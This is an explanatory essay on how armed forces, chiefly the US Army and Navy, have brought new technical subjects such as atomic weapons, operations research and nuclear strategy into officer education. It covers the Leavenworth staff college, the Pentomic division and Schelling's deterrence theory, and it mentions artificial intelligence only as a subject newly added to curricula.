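# How Militaries Have Brought New Technical Expertise into Officer Education, from Nuclear Weapons to AI

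## How are officers educated, and how does a new subject get in?

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling that officers receive at set points in their careers, as distinct from training on particular equipment or tasks. Most large armed forces provide it through a series of schools, from the academy that turns civilians into junior officers to the war college that prepares colonels for high command. Since 1945 those schools have had to add nuclear weapons, operations research (the use of data and mathematical models to improve military operations) and cyber operations to their courses, and they are now adding artificial intelligence. In each case, people outside the ordinary officer corps held much of the knowledge, and someone had to fit it into a timetable that was already full.

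### The levels of a career

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) divides an American officer's schooling into five levels by rank. An Army artillery officer begins at a military academy or in a university programme, which gives a basic awareness of the armed services. As a lieutenant and then a captain, the officer learns specialised skills and small-unit tactics at a branch school, which serves a single arm such as artillery or infantry. Promotion to major comes after roughly ten years of service and brings the chance to attend a staff college, where a course of about a year prepares officers to plan and conduct operations and campaigns. Lieutenant colonels and colonels go on to a war college, where a course of about a year covers strategy, mostly in a "joint" setting, meaning one with more than one service. The few who become generals take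 shorter courses in executive leadership.

Many officers never attend staff or war college full-time. The services select students for both on merit, and officers see war college as a step toward becoming a general or admiral, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and the future of professional military education*. Most Marine Corps students take their courses remotely from the major bases. Because officers attend the schools in sequence, a new subject also takes years to reach senior ranks. A major who finishes staff college the year before the subject is introduced may not study it until war college, if at all, and majors who do study it will need another decade or so to become generals.

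These levels are American, and so is most of the evidence about what the schools have taught, mainly because American material is easier to get. The Joint Chiefs publish their education policy, the Navy's schools put old theses and histories online, and Congress questions the colleges in public. At a 2009 U.S. House hearing, for instance, members recalled that the education reforms of the 1980s had followed military failures in Grenada and Iran, and asked whether the country needed war colleges at all. Few other countries debate their staff colleges so openly. Even the American record has gaps, and they may widen because Marine Corps University has built a pilot curriculum at the top-secret level, which outsiders cannot read.

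### Training, education and doctrine

Officers usually use "training" to mean practising a known task that an instructor can mark as done correctly or not, and "education" to mean developing judgement about situations nobody has foreseen. Aiming a gun is training and deciding how to fight a campaign is education, but much technical knowledge falls in between. Tracy and Jensen (2026) use nuclear weapons as an example in *The Next School of War*. They class their students' reading of Thomas Schelling, the theorist of deterrence and bargaining, as education, and lessons on weapons effects and delivery systems as training. They consider a wargame about breaking up an enemy's targeting network to be both in equal measure. Tracy, the president of Marine Corps University, and Jensen, a professor there, object to colleagues who use "training" as a put-down. The label matters because a faculty that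 regards a new technical subject as mere training can leave it to a short course somewhere else.

Doctrine is the officially approved account of how a force should fight, which the service publishes in manuals and teaches in its schools. It gives officers a common vocabulary and way of planning, even if they have never met. But it doesn't cover everything. Rear Admiral Stephen B. Luce, who founded the US Naval War College, made this point in a 1903 address, reprinted in *The Writings of Stephen B. Luce* (1975). An officer could learn the rules for manoeuvring ships together from the Navy's Signal Book in a comparatively short time, but the book contained nothing on formations for battle, so for those he had to rely on study and reflection. A new weapon can create the same sort of gap. If it enters service before doctrine for its use has been approved, teachers have no manual to teach from.

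### A full timetable

Existing requirements fill much of the college year before anyone proposes a new subject. US law requires six subjects in every joint course, including national military strategy, joint planning and the use of contractors to support operations, and four more in the senior phase. Testifying for the Army War College, Williams (2009) said its single curriculum had to meet Army, joint education and master's degree standards, as well as the needs of commanders around the world. Colleges also teach some subjects out of habit. Tracy and Jensen complain that students spend more time on Thucydides and the ground campaigns of the American Civil War than on modern war plans, though they don't count the hours.

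Adding a subject to the core curriculum, which every student must take, normally means cutting something else. After 2001 the American schools gave more attention to counterinsurgency. According to a George Washington University team's assessment on the U.S. Naval Institute website, critics later charged that this had come at the expense of operational warfare, military history and combined arms (the use of infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft together). A 2021 study commissioned by Senator Tom Cotton proposed replacing all political and sociological topics with warfighting courses. But an article from the National Defense University argues that a narrow curriculum of planning and doctrine could miss many of the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

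On 9 November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul of the staff and war colleges, in a memorandum that contains 33 directives according to *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026). *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) reports that the schools are to expand their teaching of joint warfare, military history, national defence strategy and artificial intelligence from the 2027–28 academic year. The first three are old subjects, and AI will have to share whatever time the schools can free with them.

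### The ways in

New expertise usually enters officer education through seven routes: compulsory hours, electives, a separate technical school, a specialist track, exercises and wargames, a research centre, and outside experts on the faculty. Schools often combine them.

Compulsory hours reach everyone in the class, including future commanders who have no interest in the subject. They also take time from other subjects and require teachers who know the material. When Marine Corps University rebuilt its staff course to cover operations in space and cyberspace as well as on land, at sea and in the air, it sent its historians to learn orbital mechanics and its political scientists to study command and control. It also needed secure rooms for the classified parts. A compulsory subject may still get very little time. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs can require every joint course to address a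 topic for three academic years, but a school can comply within its existing lessons or through a central presentation.

Electives don't change the core curriculum, but they reach only the students who choose them, and those students probably need the least persuading. The main resource electives require is faculty time. The Army War College is now creating a set of student-chosen courses that it calls the "extended core", and War Room (2026), the college's online journal, puts the work at 20 to 25 new courses of ten lessons each. That is 200 to 250 lesson plans, each with readings and group activities.

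A separate technical school teaches far fewer officers in much more depth. The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, teaches officers engineering, computer science and other technical fields to master's level and beyond. *The Naval Postgraduate School and Unrestricted Line Officer Graduate Education* (Marshall, 1993) describes programmes that ran from 18 months in management to 30 in mechanical engineering. Officers often arrived without enough calculus or physics, and in a random sample of 27 graduates, preparatory work took up 30% of the programme on average. The Navy also struggled to spare officers for study. In *The Naval Postgraduate School* (1970), McNitt, then the school's superintendent, admitted that the Navy had missed its own quotas since 1960. Too few new officers had the necessary degrees, and many of those who did were in aviation or the nuclear power programme,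 which would not release them.

Graduates' careers depend on whether their service has a specialist track, a career path with its own schooling and posts for officers expert in one technical field. The Navy has a partial version, in which line officers, who can command ships, submarines and aircraft squadrons, keep that as their main career and hold a technical "subspecialty" that they use in jobs ashore between tours at sea. In 1993 the Navy had about 4,800 posts that called for a subspecialty, 31% of them for line officers. A track like this puts experts in posts that need them, but it doesn't help commanders weigh their advice. It also takes time from officers in a system where those who miss promotion must leave. In the late 1970s the Navy dropped a programme that combined engineering with management because it kept people away from their main careers for too long. The Congressional Research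 Service's *Goldwater-Nichols and the Evolution of Officer Joint Professional Military Education (JPME)* (2016) raises the same problem about joint education, which also competes with specialised expertise for officers' time.

Wargames, in which players make decisions against an opponent under rules, can bring a new weapon into a course without a separate block of lectures. Since 2018 Marine Corps University has run an annual tournament, Sea Dragon, in which students play against each other in modern scenarios. A voluntary game attracts enthusiasts, but Hegseth's order requires every staff and war college to end its course with a standard wargame or a comprehensive examination. If a course ends with a wargame, the whole class will encounter anything the game includes. Wargames are expensive to design and referee, and players will learn the wrong lesson if the designers have misjudged what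 the weapon can do.

A new research centre is the easiest of the seven to set up inside a school, since it needs money and a few posts but no hours from the core curriculum. For the same reason, most students can finish their course without being involved in it. The Marine Corps staff college lets a small group of students, the Gray Scholars, do research for real projects on subjects such as urban warfare. After about a decade of such efforts, Marine Corps University is only now planning to make this kind of work a regular part of the curriculum in all its degree-granting schools.

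Outside experts can bring in knowledge that no serving officer has, but they reach only the people in their seminars, and the school may lose that knowledge when they leave. Hegseth's memorandum makes this route harder for civilians. New civilian teachers will not get tenure, and the schools will give them renewable three-year contracts where they can. The Pentagon also wants most full-time faculty at the senior colleges to have military or defence experience, and new "Warfighter Chairs" will go to colonels and lieutenant colonels who have just finished a command. Tracy and Jensen would keep the civilians and give them more technical training. They are judging their own reforms, and concede that it is too early to say whether those have worked.

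### Luce, steam and steel

The Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, is an early example of a school founded because of new technology. In the early 1880s the US Navy was moving from wooden sailing ships to steel and steam. The Naval Academy at Annapolis taught beginners, but there was no plan for educating officers in mid-career before the naval officer Stephen B. Luce, according to the historian Evan Wilson, quoted by the Naval War College Foundation. Luce had discussed the idea in the late 1870s with Emory Upton, a colonel at the Army's Artillery School. In 1884 he chaired a board of three officers that recommended an advanced school, and the secretary of the navy established it by General Order 325 on 6 October. When the secretary explained the decision to the Senate, he cited armoured ships, rams, torpedo boats and high-power guns.

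Yet the college mainly taught the conduct of war and international law, not how those things worked. Luce thought the new machinery would do harm unless people who understood war controlled it. He also thought nobody was yet competent to teach war at sea, so the staff would have to work the subject out with the students. Nine officers attended the first course, which ran for less than a month in September 1885 in a former almshouse. The second, in 1886, had 21 students and lasted nearly three months. Luce recruited a naval captain, Alfred Thayer Mahan, whose lectures became a famous book on sea power, and a lieutenant, William McCarty Little, who developed naval wargaming. He also brought in an Army officer and an international lawyer to teach. The board had preferred Newport partly because scholars from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could easily visit.

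Many technically minded officers saw little point in all this and wanted their colleagues to concentrate on the new equipment. In January 1889 the Navy merged the college with the Torpedo Station on a nearby island, where officers learned to make and use torpedoes. Luce, who retired the next month, wrote to the incoming secretary that the two had nothing in common: "One had to do with Materiel the other with Personnel." The station dealt with making one weapon, while the college taught the intelligent use of all of them. Luce's editors credit this letter with helping to save the college, but they also call their book "a volume of hero worship". The guide to the U.S. Naval War College Archives' *Stephen B. Luce papers* also credits two allies: the head of the Torpedo Station, who had sent officers to the classes, and the lawyer, who became assistant secretary of the navy.

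Story (1968) writes in *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy* that Luce's plan for the curriculum had also included mathematics, astronomy and hydrography (the charting of waters), and that the postgraduate school took over the technical portion in 1909. The handover was probably less direct than that, because the new school had its own origin in the American battle fleet's world cruise of 1907 to 1909. Propulsion, guns and wireless sets kept failing during the cruise, and the secretary of the navy agreed that line officers needed more science. The postgraduate school opened at Annapolis as a school of marine engineering with ten students. Congress made it a separate institution in 1947, and the Navy moved it to Monterey in December 1951. Strategy was still taught in Rhode Island, so an officer who wanted to study both had to fit two long courses, on opposite coasts,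 between tours at sea.

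## How did the US Army's staff college take in atomic weapons?

The US Army's staff college is the Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its main course lasted about ten months, and for most of the 1950s more than 500 American officers took it each year. The college also wrote much of the Army's doctrine. In the 1950–51 school year, its staff reviewed or began work on 132 field manuals as well as teaching. When atomic weapons arrived, the same faculty had to work out how an army would fight with them and teach this to officers, often in the same year.

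### Teaching without the data

The Army hardly studied the atomic bomb as a battlefield weapon for several years after 1945, according to *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare* (Reinhardt, 1964), a short history based mainly on Reinhardt's experience as an instructor at Leavenworth. Bombs were scarce, only the largest bombers could carry them, and senior officers thought of them as a way to destroy cities. In 1949 Lieutenant General Manton Eddy, the college's commandant, told a faculty group that included Reinhardt to draft a manual on the "tactical" use of atomic weapons, meaning use on or near the battlefield, and to add lessons on the subject to the course. The head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military's atomic weapons office, told Reinhardt, "It is not a tactical weapon," and challenged him to show how it could be used as one.

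The college already had some atomic lectures, but they covered little. *Creating the Capacity for Innovation* (Woods, 2011), a doctoral thesis on the Army between 1945 and 1960, found that the bomb first appeared in the curriculum in 1947–48, as part of a general class on "Trends in Warfare". In 1948 instructors advised troops to respect the bomb but not fear it, describing the danger as "less deadly than many booby traps". Eddy's predecessor called the lessons on future war the "Buck Rogers phase", after the comic-strip spaceman. Eddy then ordered instructors to raise new developments in almost every class. A fifteen-hour block on the infantry division in defence, for instance, had to close with a discussion of what atomic bombardment would do to the position, though nobody at the college really knew.

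To find out, Eddy went to the Operations Research Office, a group of civilian scientists working for the Army under a contract with Johns Hopkins University. By December 1949 the two staffs were working together, and they produced four studies. The first covered how a weapon's effects change with its energy, the second how atomic weapons would have affected battles of the Second World War, the third Army operations in general, and the fourth a war in Western Europe. This was the Army's first analysis of the question based on evidence, though the analysts admitted that the evidence left "much to be desired". American tests in 1946 and 1948 had mostly measured things of interest to scientists. The Army didn't get a test that focused much on tactical effects until 1951, and by early 1952 it considered much of the studies' data, especially on radiation, out of date.

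Instructors had to improvise in the meantime. Admiral Parsons of the Special Weapons Project told the faculty they could assume that atomic bombs had at least the safeguards of ordinary high-explosive (HE) bombs, and could therefore plan tactics and logistics "practically identical to those for the largest HE bomb". Reinhardt says this helped, and it probably did for lessons on storing, moving and delivering a bomb. But a ground commander also needs to know how far from his own troops the bomb must explode and what it will do to enemy troops, and all the data on effects remained highly classified.

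In early 1950 Reinhardt got permission to read a long top-secret manuscript, *Effects of Atomic Weapons*, so that he could prepare lessons. About six months later the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department published it openly, with only technical revisions. The Army issued the college's manual, FM 100-31, *Tactical Use of Atomic Weapons*, in November 1951 and classified it Confidential after much high-level discussion. Yet readers of the published *Effects of Atomic Weapons* could work out data classified well above Confidential, accurately enough to teach from. Those who wanted to declassify the teaching stressed this.

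At this point an ordinary student at Leavenworth got a short series of classified lectures and a few classified lessons on using atomic weapons at corps level (a corps is a formation of several divisions). Officers with a special clearance could take a five-day course at Sandia Base in New Mexico. The restrictions then eased gradually. Service journals began printing articles on atomic tactics in 1952, and in August 1953 the *New York Times* reported the publication of "the first book on atomic tactics", by Reinhardt and another Leavenworth instructor, William Kintner. The Army's schools did not receive unclassified reference data until the spring of 1954. That spring the United States exploded a 15-megaton thermonuclear bomb, about 750 times as powerful as the figure President Truman had announced for Hiroshima, and its fallout injured islanders and Japanese fishermen far away. Reinhardt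 thought tactics were by then further behind the technology than they had been in the late 1940s.

Secrecy only partly explains why the college was slow to teach atomic warfare. From the 1952–53 school year, Army guidance required every tactical lesson to assume that the enemy had atomic weapons. A later study found that only 15 to 20% of the curriculum took them into account between 1952 and 1955, although instructors had had the published book on their effects since 1950. Woods attributes some of the delay to the Army's own position, because its generals would weaken their case for more soldiers if they argued that atomic weapons had transformed war, but would look old-fashioned if they denied it. The commandant from 1952 to 1954, Major General Henry Hodes, had come from Korea and was more interested in conventional tactics. He also wanted debate among experienced officers, rather than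 new technology, to set the direction of doctrine.

The college gave specialists far more instruction. *The History of Fort Leavenworth 1952-63* (Barnard, 1964), the college's own account, describes a six-week course in nuclear weapons that began in the autumn of 1952. By 1956 the college offered a five-week course for officers chosen from across the Army and a three-and-a-half-week course for selected graduates of its main courses. Students learned to use slide rules, damage templates and scaling laws, which convert the effects of one size of explosion into those of another. So the Army was training a small number of officers to calculate a nuclear strike well before most of the majors who might command or plan one had spent much time on the subject.

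### Davidson's slow method

By 1954 the Army was under heavy pressure to change faster. President Eisenhower wanted to spend less on defence and rely more on nuclear weapons, and in December 1953 the defence secretary ordered cuts of almost 20% in the Army's manpower by June 1955. *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine*, published by the Association of the United States Army, describes an offer that Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made in the hope of winning the Army over: the president would let Army commanders decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, thought the cuts would leave it unable to deter its enemies or keep its commitments in Europe. He also ordered studies of how to get more fighting power from fewer people, and much of that work went to Leavenworth.

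Major General Garrison Davidson became commandant of the staff college in July 1954, though he had never attended it. He had just spent three years with the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a research body serving the secretary of defense, where he worked on studies of nuclear, chemical and biological war. He thought Army doctrine contained "too much opinion and not enough reason", and he left the group believing that careful analysis could reduce how much officers had to rely on opinion.

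That autumn Davidson asked a committee under Colonel Ernest Easterbrook whether the course was still teaching the tactics of the last war. The committee found that the atomic material was as current as security rules allowed, but that the college had added it piecemeal and its significance got lost among other subjects. The members split over what to do. One group wanted to teach war with atomic weapons on both sides as the normal case, and war without them as a special operation. The other argued that nobody could predict which kind of war would come, so officers should prepare for several. Davidson agreed with the second group, but he still told instructors to consider the effect of atomic weapons on both sides in every problem, and he put them through a programme on the subject.

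Woods gives most attention to Davidson's five-step method for producing doctrine. Officers would first describe the battlefield they expected at a future date, then the types of operation the Army would have to carry out there, and then the capabilities those operations needed. Davidson regarded this third step as critical, because without it the Army would end up with weapons and units it had no use for. The last two steps, which would feed into each other, would test and refine the ideas through experiments, field trials and scientific work.

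Davidson also reorganised the college to do this work. The research staff was to grow from 12 officers to 42. One department would look ten years ahead and another five, and instructors would look after current doctrine because they taught it. A third research office would handle outside requests, of which the college had received almost 50 in part of one school year. He estimated that these requests left only 15% of the college's research effort for doctrine. The long-range department would finish a set of principles every three years, pass them to the others and start again, with the first cycle due to end in June 1958.

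Davidson was willing to teach ideas that the Army had not yet approved. A major at Leavenworth might command a division fifteen years later, and Davidson doubted that current techniques alone would be much use to him then. The 1955–56 class therefore used draft doctrine on atomic warfare, but Davidson insisted that instructors tell students it was only the college's best tentative thinking.

He also worried about the same long gap among generals, many of whom had left Leavenworth before it taught anything about atomic weapons. When he left in 1956, he asked for a refresher course in tactics for officers with 20 years' service. He didn't get it, but in March 1957 the college started a two-week nuclear course for senior commanders and their staffs.

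### McGarr's new course

The Army chose its new division two years before the first cycle was due to finish. On 15 May 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, Ridgway's successor as chief of staff, approved the broad outline of a design called PENTANA. According to Davidson, some of its concepts came from three officers at the Army War College. Taylor wanted a force that could fight with or without atomic weapons. He told his staff he had no doubt they could draw such an organisation on a chart, but he wondered whether the Army could afford the actual force. He also said there was no experience to guide planning for the next 10 to 15 years.

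Woods thinks Taylor was mainly trying to protect the Army's place in national strategy and its share of the budget, though other historians think the budget mattered less. Davidson had once told his staff that anyone who defined good tactics as "the opinion of the senior officer present" was wrong. In his final letter as commandant, in July, he complained that superiors sent down new concepts in too much detail and with deadlines too short for anyone below to think about them.

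His successor, Major General Lionel McGarr, was a much-decorated infantry commander with little experience of staff work. Ivan Birrer, the college's civilian educational adviser, believed that Taylor had told McGarr to "get Leavenworth into the present century". In September 1956 two majors, Richard Hallock and John Cushman, brought McGarr an unsolicited plan. They called the college's teaching out of date, sterile and unimaginative, and said its doctrine was still that of the Second World War in Europe with atomic weapons superficially added. Easterbrook's committee had made a milder version of this criticism two years earlier, but Hallock and Cushman proposed to replace the college's organisation and content while it was still teaching that year's class. McGarr agreed and made them a shadow staff, with orders to see the plan through and report anyone who resisted. McGarr's deputy, Brigadier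 General William Train, later described the year as one of the most difficult of his life.

While the existing departments taught the 1956–57 class, a growing second group of instructors rewrote the whole course for the next class, building it around the new division, whose design was still changing. The Continental Army Command, which supervised the Army's schools, let McGarr teach draft doctrine awaiting the Army's approval. Where the approved version was missing or out of date, he could even use doctrine awaiting the command's own approval.

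McGarr also weakened the college's checks on its own lessons. Until then, a central "murder board" had reviewed them. He gave that job to the departments and, according to Woods, relaxed the standards to go faster. Barnard presents the same change as sensible decentralisation, which a commission of educators and retired generals had recommended in 1956. Both may be right, since departments can reasonably review their own lessons in a settled subject. But the departments were also writing the doctrine on atomic warfare, so they were reviewing lessons based on their own guesses.

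The finished 1957–58 course had more than 1,200 academic hours. McGarr gave 60% of them to applying doctrine in practical problems and expanded a block on future war from 60 hours to 80. The premise was that all future ground operations would be "completely atomic", because they would take place under the threat of atomic weapons. McGarr divided them into "active" operations, in which atomic weapons were being used, and "nonactive" ones, in which they could be used at any time. By this definition, even a guerrilla campaign counted as atomic. But the teaching of fundamentals and most tactics assumed active use, and students practised nonactive operations only until they could handle both kinds equally well.

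### What the figures count

Woods collects figures from McGarr's own reports on how much of the course dealt with each type of war. General war meant a war between the major powers, which the college always assumed would be nuclear. The last column of the table, found by multiplying these figures, shows the share of the course in which at least one side used nuclear weapons.

| School year | General war | Limited war | Situations short of war | Part of limited war with nuclear weapons in use | Total with nuclear weapons in use |
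|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–57 | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% | not given | not given |
| 1957–58 | 45% | 48% | 7% | 70% | 79% |
| 1959–60 | 35% | 55% | 10% | 50% | 63% |
| 1960–61 | 35% | 55% | 10% | 45% | 60% |

McGarr's rhetoric about an atomic revolution was strongest in his first year, and these figures show that the course then moved away from nuclear war. Limited war's share rose from zero to more than half, and the part of it fought without nuclear weapons kept growing. McGarr thought that as the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons, a general war became less likely and smaller conflicts more likely. The college set 89% of its problems in Western Europe in 1956–57 but only 14% in 1960–61, when more than half were set in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

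Woods calls the figures percentages of the curriculum, which suggests shares of all 1,200 hours. Barnard reports almost the same split for 1957–58 but applies it only to practical problems with a geographical setting. Barnard's reading is probably better, since a lesson on staff procedure needn't belong to any particular kind of war. Either way, the percentages describe the scenarios used rather than the subjects studied. A student who spent an afternoon organising a division's supplies in a general war was mostly studying logistics, and the nuclear weapons might affect only where he put the depots.

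McGarr's plan for 1958–59 set aside much less time for the weapons themselves. A basic nuclear weapons block of 45 hours, under 4% of 1,200 hours, gave students the knowledge they needed for problems later in the course. Unconventional warfare, which had barely been covered two years earlier, got a block of 30 hours.

Hardy (2019), an Army major who helped run a course for strategists at the Army War College, gives a much larger number in *An Appeal for a Nuclear Perspective in Army Education*. He writes that nuclear studies at the staff college "peaked at 600 hours of core curriculum by 1960". He doesn't define nuclear studies, but the 600 hours can't all have been lessons about the weapons themselves if the basic block took 45. The figure could include every practical problem in which someone used nuclear weapons. If 60% of 1,200 hours went on practical problems and 79% of those involved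 nuclear use, the total for 1957–58 comes to about 570 hours. The same calculation for 1959–60 gives only about 450. A figure near 600 is therefore possible on a broad definition, but the peak would then fall before 1960. Comparing Hardy's number with the few hours a modern course might spend on nuclear deterrence would be misleading, because they measure different things.

### The Pentomic division

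Taylor announced the new division in October 1956. The name "Pentomic" combined "penta", for five, with "atomic" (Byler, 2020, *The Pentomic Transition*). Each division had five battle groups, each battle group five companies and each company five platoons. Taylor imagined these units spread out like the squares of a checkerboard, with wide gaps between them, making the battlefield much deeper than in earlier wars. Troops spread out this way make a poorer target for an atomic weapon, but they have to move quickly and stay in touch over long distances. The doctrine also often relied on weapons or supporting units that did not yet exist.

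The Army had done some testing, but mostly of an earlier design, the Atomic Field Army, which cut about 4,000 soldiers from the infantry division. The results were generally poor, and the 1955 trials suggested that a division needed to be larger to fight both atomic and conventional war. Davidson had told his staff to give that design only a minor place in the 1956–57 course, but McGarr's instructors wrote the Pentomic division into the whole of the following year's course before it had passed any major field test.

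In the spring of 1957, members of an Army review of officer education found that infantry units had been converting for almost a year with texts that the Army had "written and distributed on a crash basis". They attributed this to the Army's inability to produce manuals quickly and cleared the schools of blame. They could also have raised concerns about the doctrine in the texts, but they didn't question whether it was any good. The review's president was also the deputy commander of the Continental Army Command, which was responsible for the college.

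By 1959 reports from the converted units were increasingly negative, and the command was already looking at a heavier replacement. McGarr now wanted any change to be orderly and based on what units had actually achieved, much as Davidson had asked in 1956. Officers elsewhere had begun to dismiss his staff's comments as "Leavenworth Propaganda". According to Woods, the Army had given up the Pentomic concept by early 1961. Byler says the organisation lasted a little more than six years from its announcement, perhaps because he counts until the last divisions had changed over. Even by the later date, a major who finished the 1957–58 course had learned to run a type of division that disappeared long before he could expect to command one.

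Few people have defended the Pentomic division. Harold K. Johnson, who became chief of staff a few years after it was abandoned, said it would have struggled to fight its way out of a wet paper bag. Reinhardt thought that neither the Army's organisation nor its doctrine was ready when weapons small enough for an infantry battalion appeared around 1960. By then he had also seen wargames that cast doubt on fighting with atomic weapons at all. Permission to fire could take days to arrive, and when both sides used the weapons, the usual outcome was a destructive stalemate in the country that the United States was trying to save. Students found this hard to accept, and at one military school they nicknamed a lecturer on these studies "that genius who could lose a unilateral atomic war".

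Woods accepts that the Pentomic division failed but thinks historians are wrong to judge the Army of the 1950s by its products, because nobody can reliably predict the next war in peacetime. He would judge it by whether it had built a lasting ability to form, test and revise ideas, and he credits it with three advances. Officers came to accept operations research as a source of professional knowledge, the Army set up a regular system for developing new equipment and units, and Leavenworth moved from training staff officers for the last war towards educating them for the next one. In his view, the Pentomic division came about because Taylor and McGarr bypassed these new processes.

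Some evidence supports this argument. McGarr ended up wanting the process he had pushed aside, and Birrer thought Davidson's outline shaped the Army's approach to doctrine until the late 1970s, though Birrer had been Davidson's adviser and was hardly neutral. But the argument is hard to disprove, because Woods can credit the system with whatever went well and blame impatient generals for the rest. The chief of staff was able to bypass the system with one decision in May 1956, so it gave students little protection against learning untested doctrine. Woods concedes that it did little to prepare the Army for Vietnam.

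Leavenworth did not keep the capacity that Woods describes, either. In 1962 the Army created a Combat Developments Command and gave it most of the responsibility for writing new doctrine, along with the college's development work. The college's head of resident instruction then became responsible for keeping its lessons consistent with doctrine that others had written.

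## How did the war colleges teach nuclear strategy, and why did the teaching shrink?

At Leavenworth in the 1950s, atomic lessons dealt mainly with using the weapons in battle. Nuclear strategy is a separate subject that covers how to persuade an enemy not to attack, how to bargain with him when each side can destroy the other, and how to keep a war from growing. An officer could be skilled with damage templates and never have thought about any of this. American officers studied it mainly at the war colleges, whose graduates would later advise the politicians who decided such questions.

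### The National War College

The National War College opened in Washington on 3 September 1946, about a year after Hiroshima, on the site of the old Army War College. *The National War College* (Breslin-Smith, 2017) describes a ten-month programme for officers and diplomats about twenty years into their careers. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, wanted the college to develop doctrine rather than follow it. He also expected that officers would eventually need to graduate from it, as a rule, to hold the highest posts.

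The National War College's deputy commandant for foreign affairs was George Kennan, a diplomat whose analysis of Soviet conduct had just circulated in the Truman administration. In the autumn term, Kennan taught foreign policy and "measures short of war" with scholars on temporary appointments, including Bernard Brodie and Sherman Kent from Yale. In the spring, the military faculty taught the use of armed force to achieve policy aims. Kennan recalled that they had almost no American doctrine to start from, because American writers had written almost nothing in a century about how war relates to politics.

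Earlier that year, Brodie had edited a book on the atomic bomb, *The Absolute Weapon*. Until then, he wrote, the armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, but in future their main task would be to prevent them. McGiffin (2019), in *The Lost Art of Deterrence Education*, still calls this Brodie's axiom. The idea did not fit neatly into the new college's timetable. The scholars covered alternatives to war in the autumn and the officers covered military power in the spring, but deterrence belonged to both terms because it uses military power to avoid war.

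For a few years the college helped to make strategy as well as teach it. President Truman came to lectures, and Kennan remembered cabinet members, generals and senators sitting "at our feet". In June 1953, just after that year's students had graduated, President Eisenhower used the building for Project Solarium, in which three teams argued for different policies towards the Soviet Union. Kennan led the team that favoured political containment, and another team considered a harder line backed by the threat of nuclear retaliation. Breslin-Smith's account is a fond one, since she taught at the college for 14 years and wrote for its seventieth anniversary, but the list of participants is still impressive.

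### The Air War College and the bomber

The Air War College at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama also began with a broad course. Wadle and Venable (2025), in *Breadth or Depth*, found that its first curriculum, from about 1952, gave half the work to international relations and global strategy and half to air warfare. They don't give separate hours for atomic warfare. The Air Force then expected to rely mainly on atomic bombs in a war with the Soviet Union, so a good part of the air warfare half probably covered their use.

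The Air Force also had a strategic theory that was older than the atomic bomb. Between the world wars, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, also at Maxwell from 1931, taught that long-range bombers could win a war by themselves, and the school's graduates wrote the plan for bombing Germany. In *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, Wyrick (2016) argues that Strategic Air Command, the force that flew the nuclear bombers, carried this theory over to atomic weapons. On that view, the atomic bomb was a far more efficient way to do what the Air Force already intended, so officers who believed this had little reason to look for a new theory.

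### Why the theory came from civilians

The Air Force nevertheless paid for much of the work that challenged its thinking. RAND, a research organisation in California, began as an Air Force project in 1946 and became an independent non-profit two years later. Brodie moved there from Yale, joining a staff that included Herman Kahn and Albert Wohlstetter. In the early 1950s Wohlstetter's team studied where the Air Force should base its bombers and concluded that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on its overseas bases. Planners therefore needed to count the bombers that an enemy would expect to survive his first strike, because only those would deter him.

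Civilians had several advantages in this work. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so a general's experience counted for less than usual. Economists and mathematicians had tools for problems in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. An analyst could also study one question for a decade, while an officer usually moved to a new post after two or three years. Each service's budget depended on the answers, which made it hard for a serving officer to conclude that his service needed fewer weapons. This last advantage is less clear-cut, since the Air Force largely funded RAND.

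The economist Thomas Schelling, who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, produced some of the best-known arguments. One explains why a threat can be too large to believe. Suppose an enemy might seize an outlying city that is worth 10 to him and 50 to the defender, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war (the numbers are invented). The defender could threaten all-out war if the city falls. But if it did fall, the defender would have to choose between losing 50 and losing 1,000. The enemy knows the defender would rather lose 50, so he doesn't believe the threat.

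Schelling proposed threatening a *risk* of war instead. The defender stations troops in the city, perhaps too few to hold it, so that any attack starts fighting that could get out of control through panic, a misread signal or a local commander's decision. If the chance of this is 2%, each side's expected loss is 20 (2% of 1,000). The enemy hopes to gain only 10, so he should stay out. He can believe that the defender would run this risk to make an attacker withdraw, because the defender would lose 50 by giving up the city. With these numbers, any risk between about 1% and 5% works. If the risk is lower, the enemy attacks anyway, and if it is higher, the defender would rather give up the city.

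In this argument, a garrison that is certain to lose can still deter an attack because it makes events harder to control. That goes against much of what officers learn, since commanders try to remove uncertainty and judge a garrison by whether it can win. The argument also has weaknesses. It requires both sides to judge the stakes and the risk in roughly the same way, and the defender to have forces and plans that let him act in small steps. Small risks also add up. Ten confrontations that each carry a 2% chance of war give about an 18% chance of at least one war.

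### The plan Kennedy rejected

The United States had no such plan in 1961. Each service had planned separately for nuclear war until Eisenhower ordered a single plan in 1960. Strategic Air Command's version, the Single Integrated Operational Plan or SIOP-62, called for thousands of nuclear strikes on every communist country allied with the Soviet Union or China. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed President Kennedy on it on 13 September 1961, a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. According to Wyrick, Kennedy dismissed it as overkill and thought it too inflexible to use. The plan gave him no way to run the kind of small, controlled risk over Berlin that Schelling described.

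Wyrick, a missile officer, asks how airmen who prized flexibility could have written such a plan. He blames Strategic Air Command's isolation from critics, its devotion to the bombing theory, and a system under General Curtis LeMay that punished any departure from regulations and rewarded loyalty generously. He explains the plan's rigidity persuasively but understates the politicians' responsibility, since the planners were following Eisenhower's declared policy of massive retaliation.

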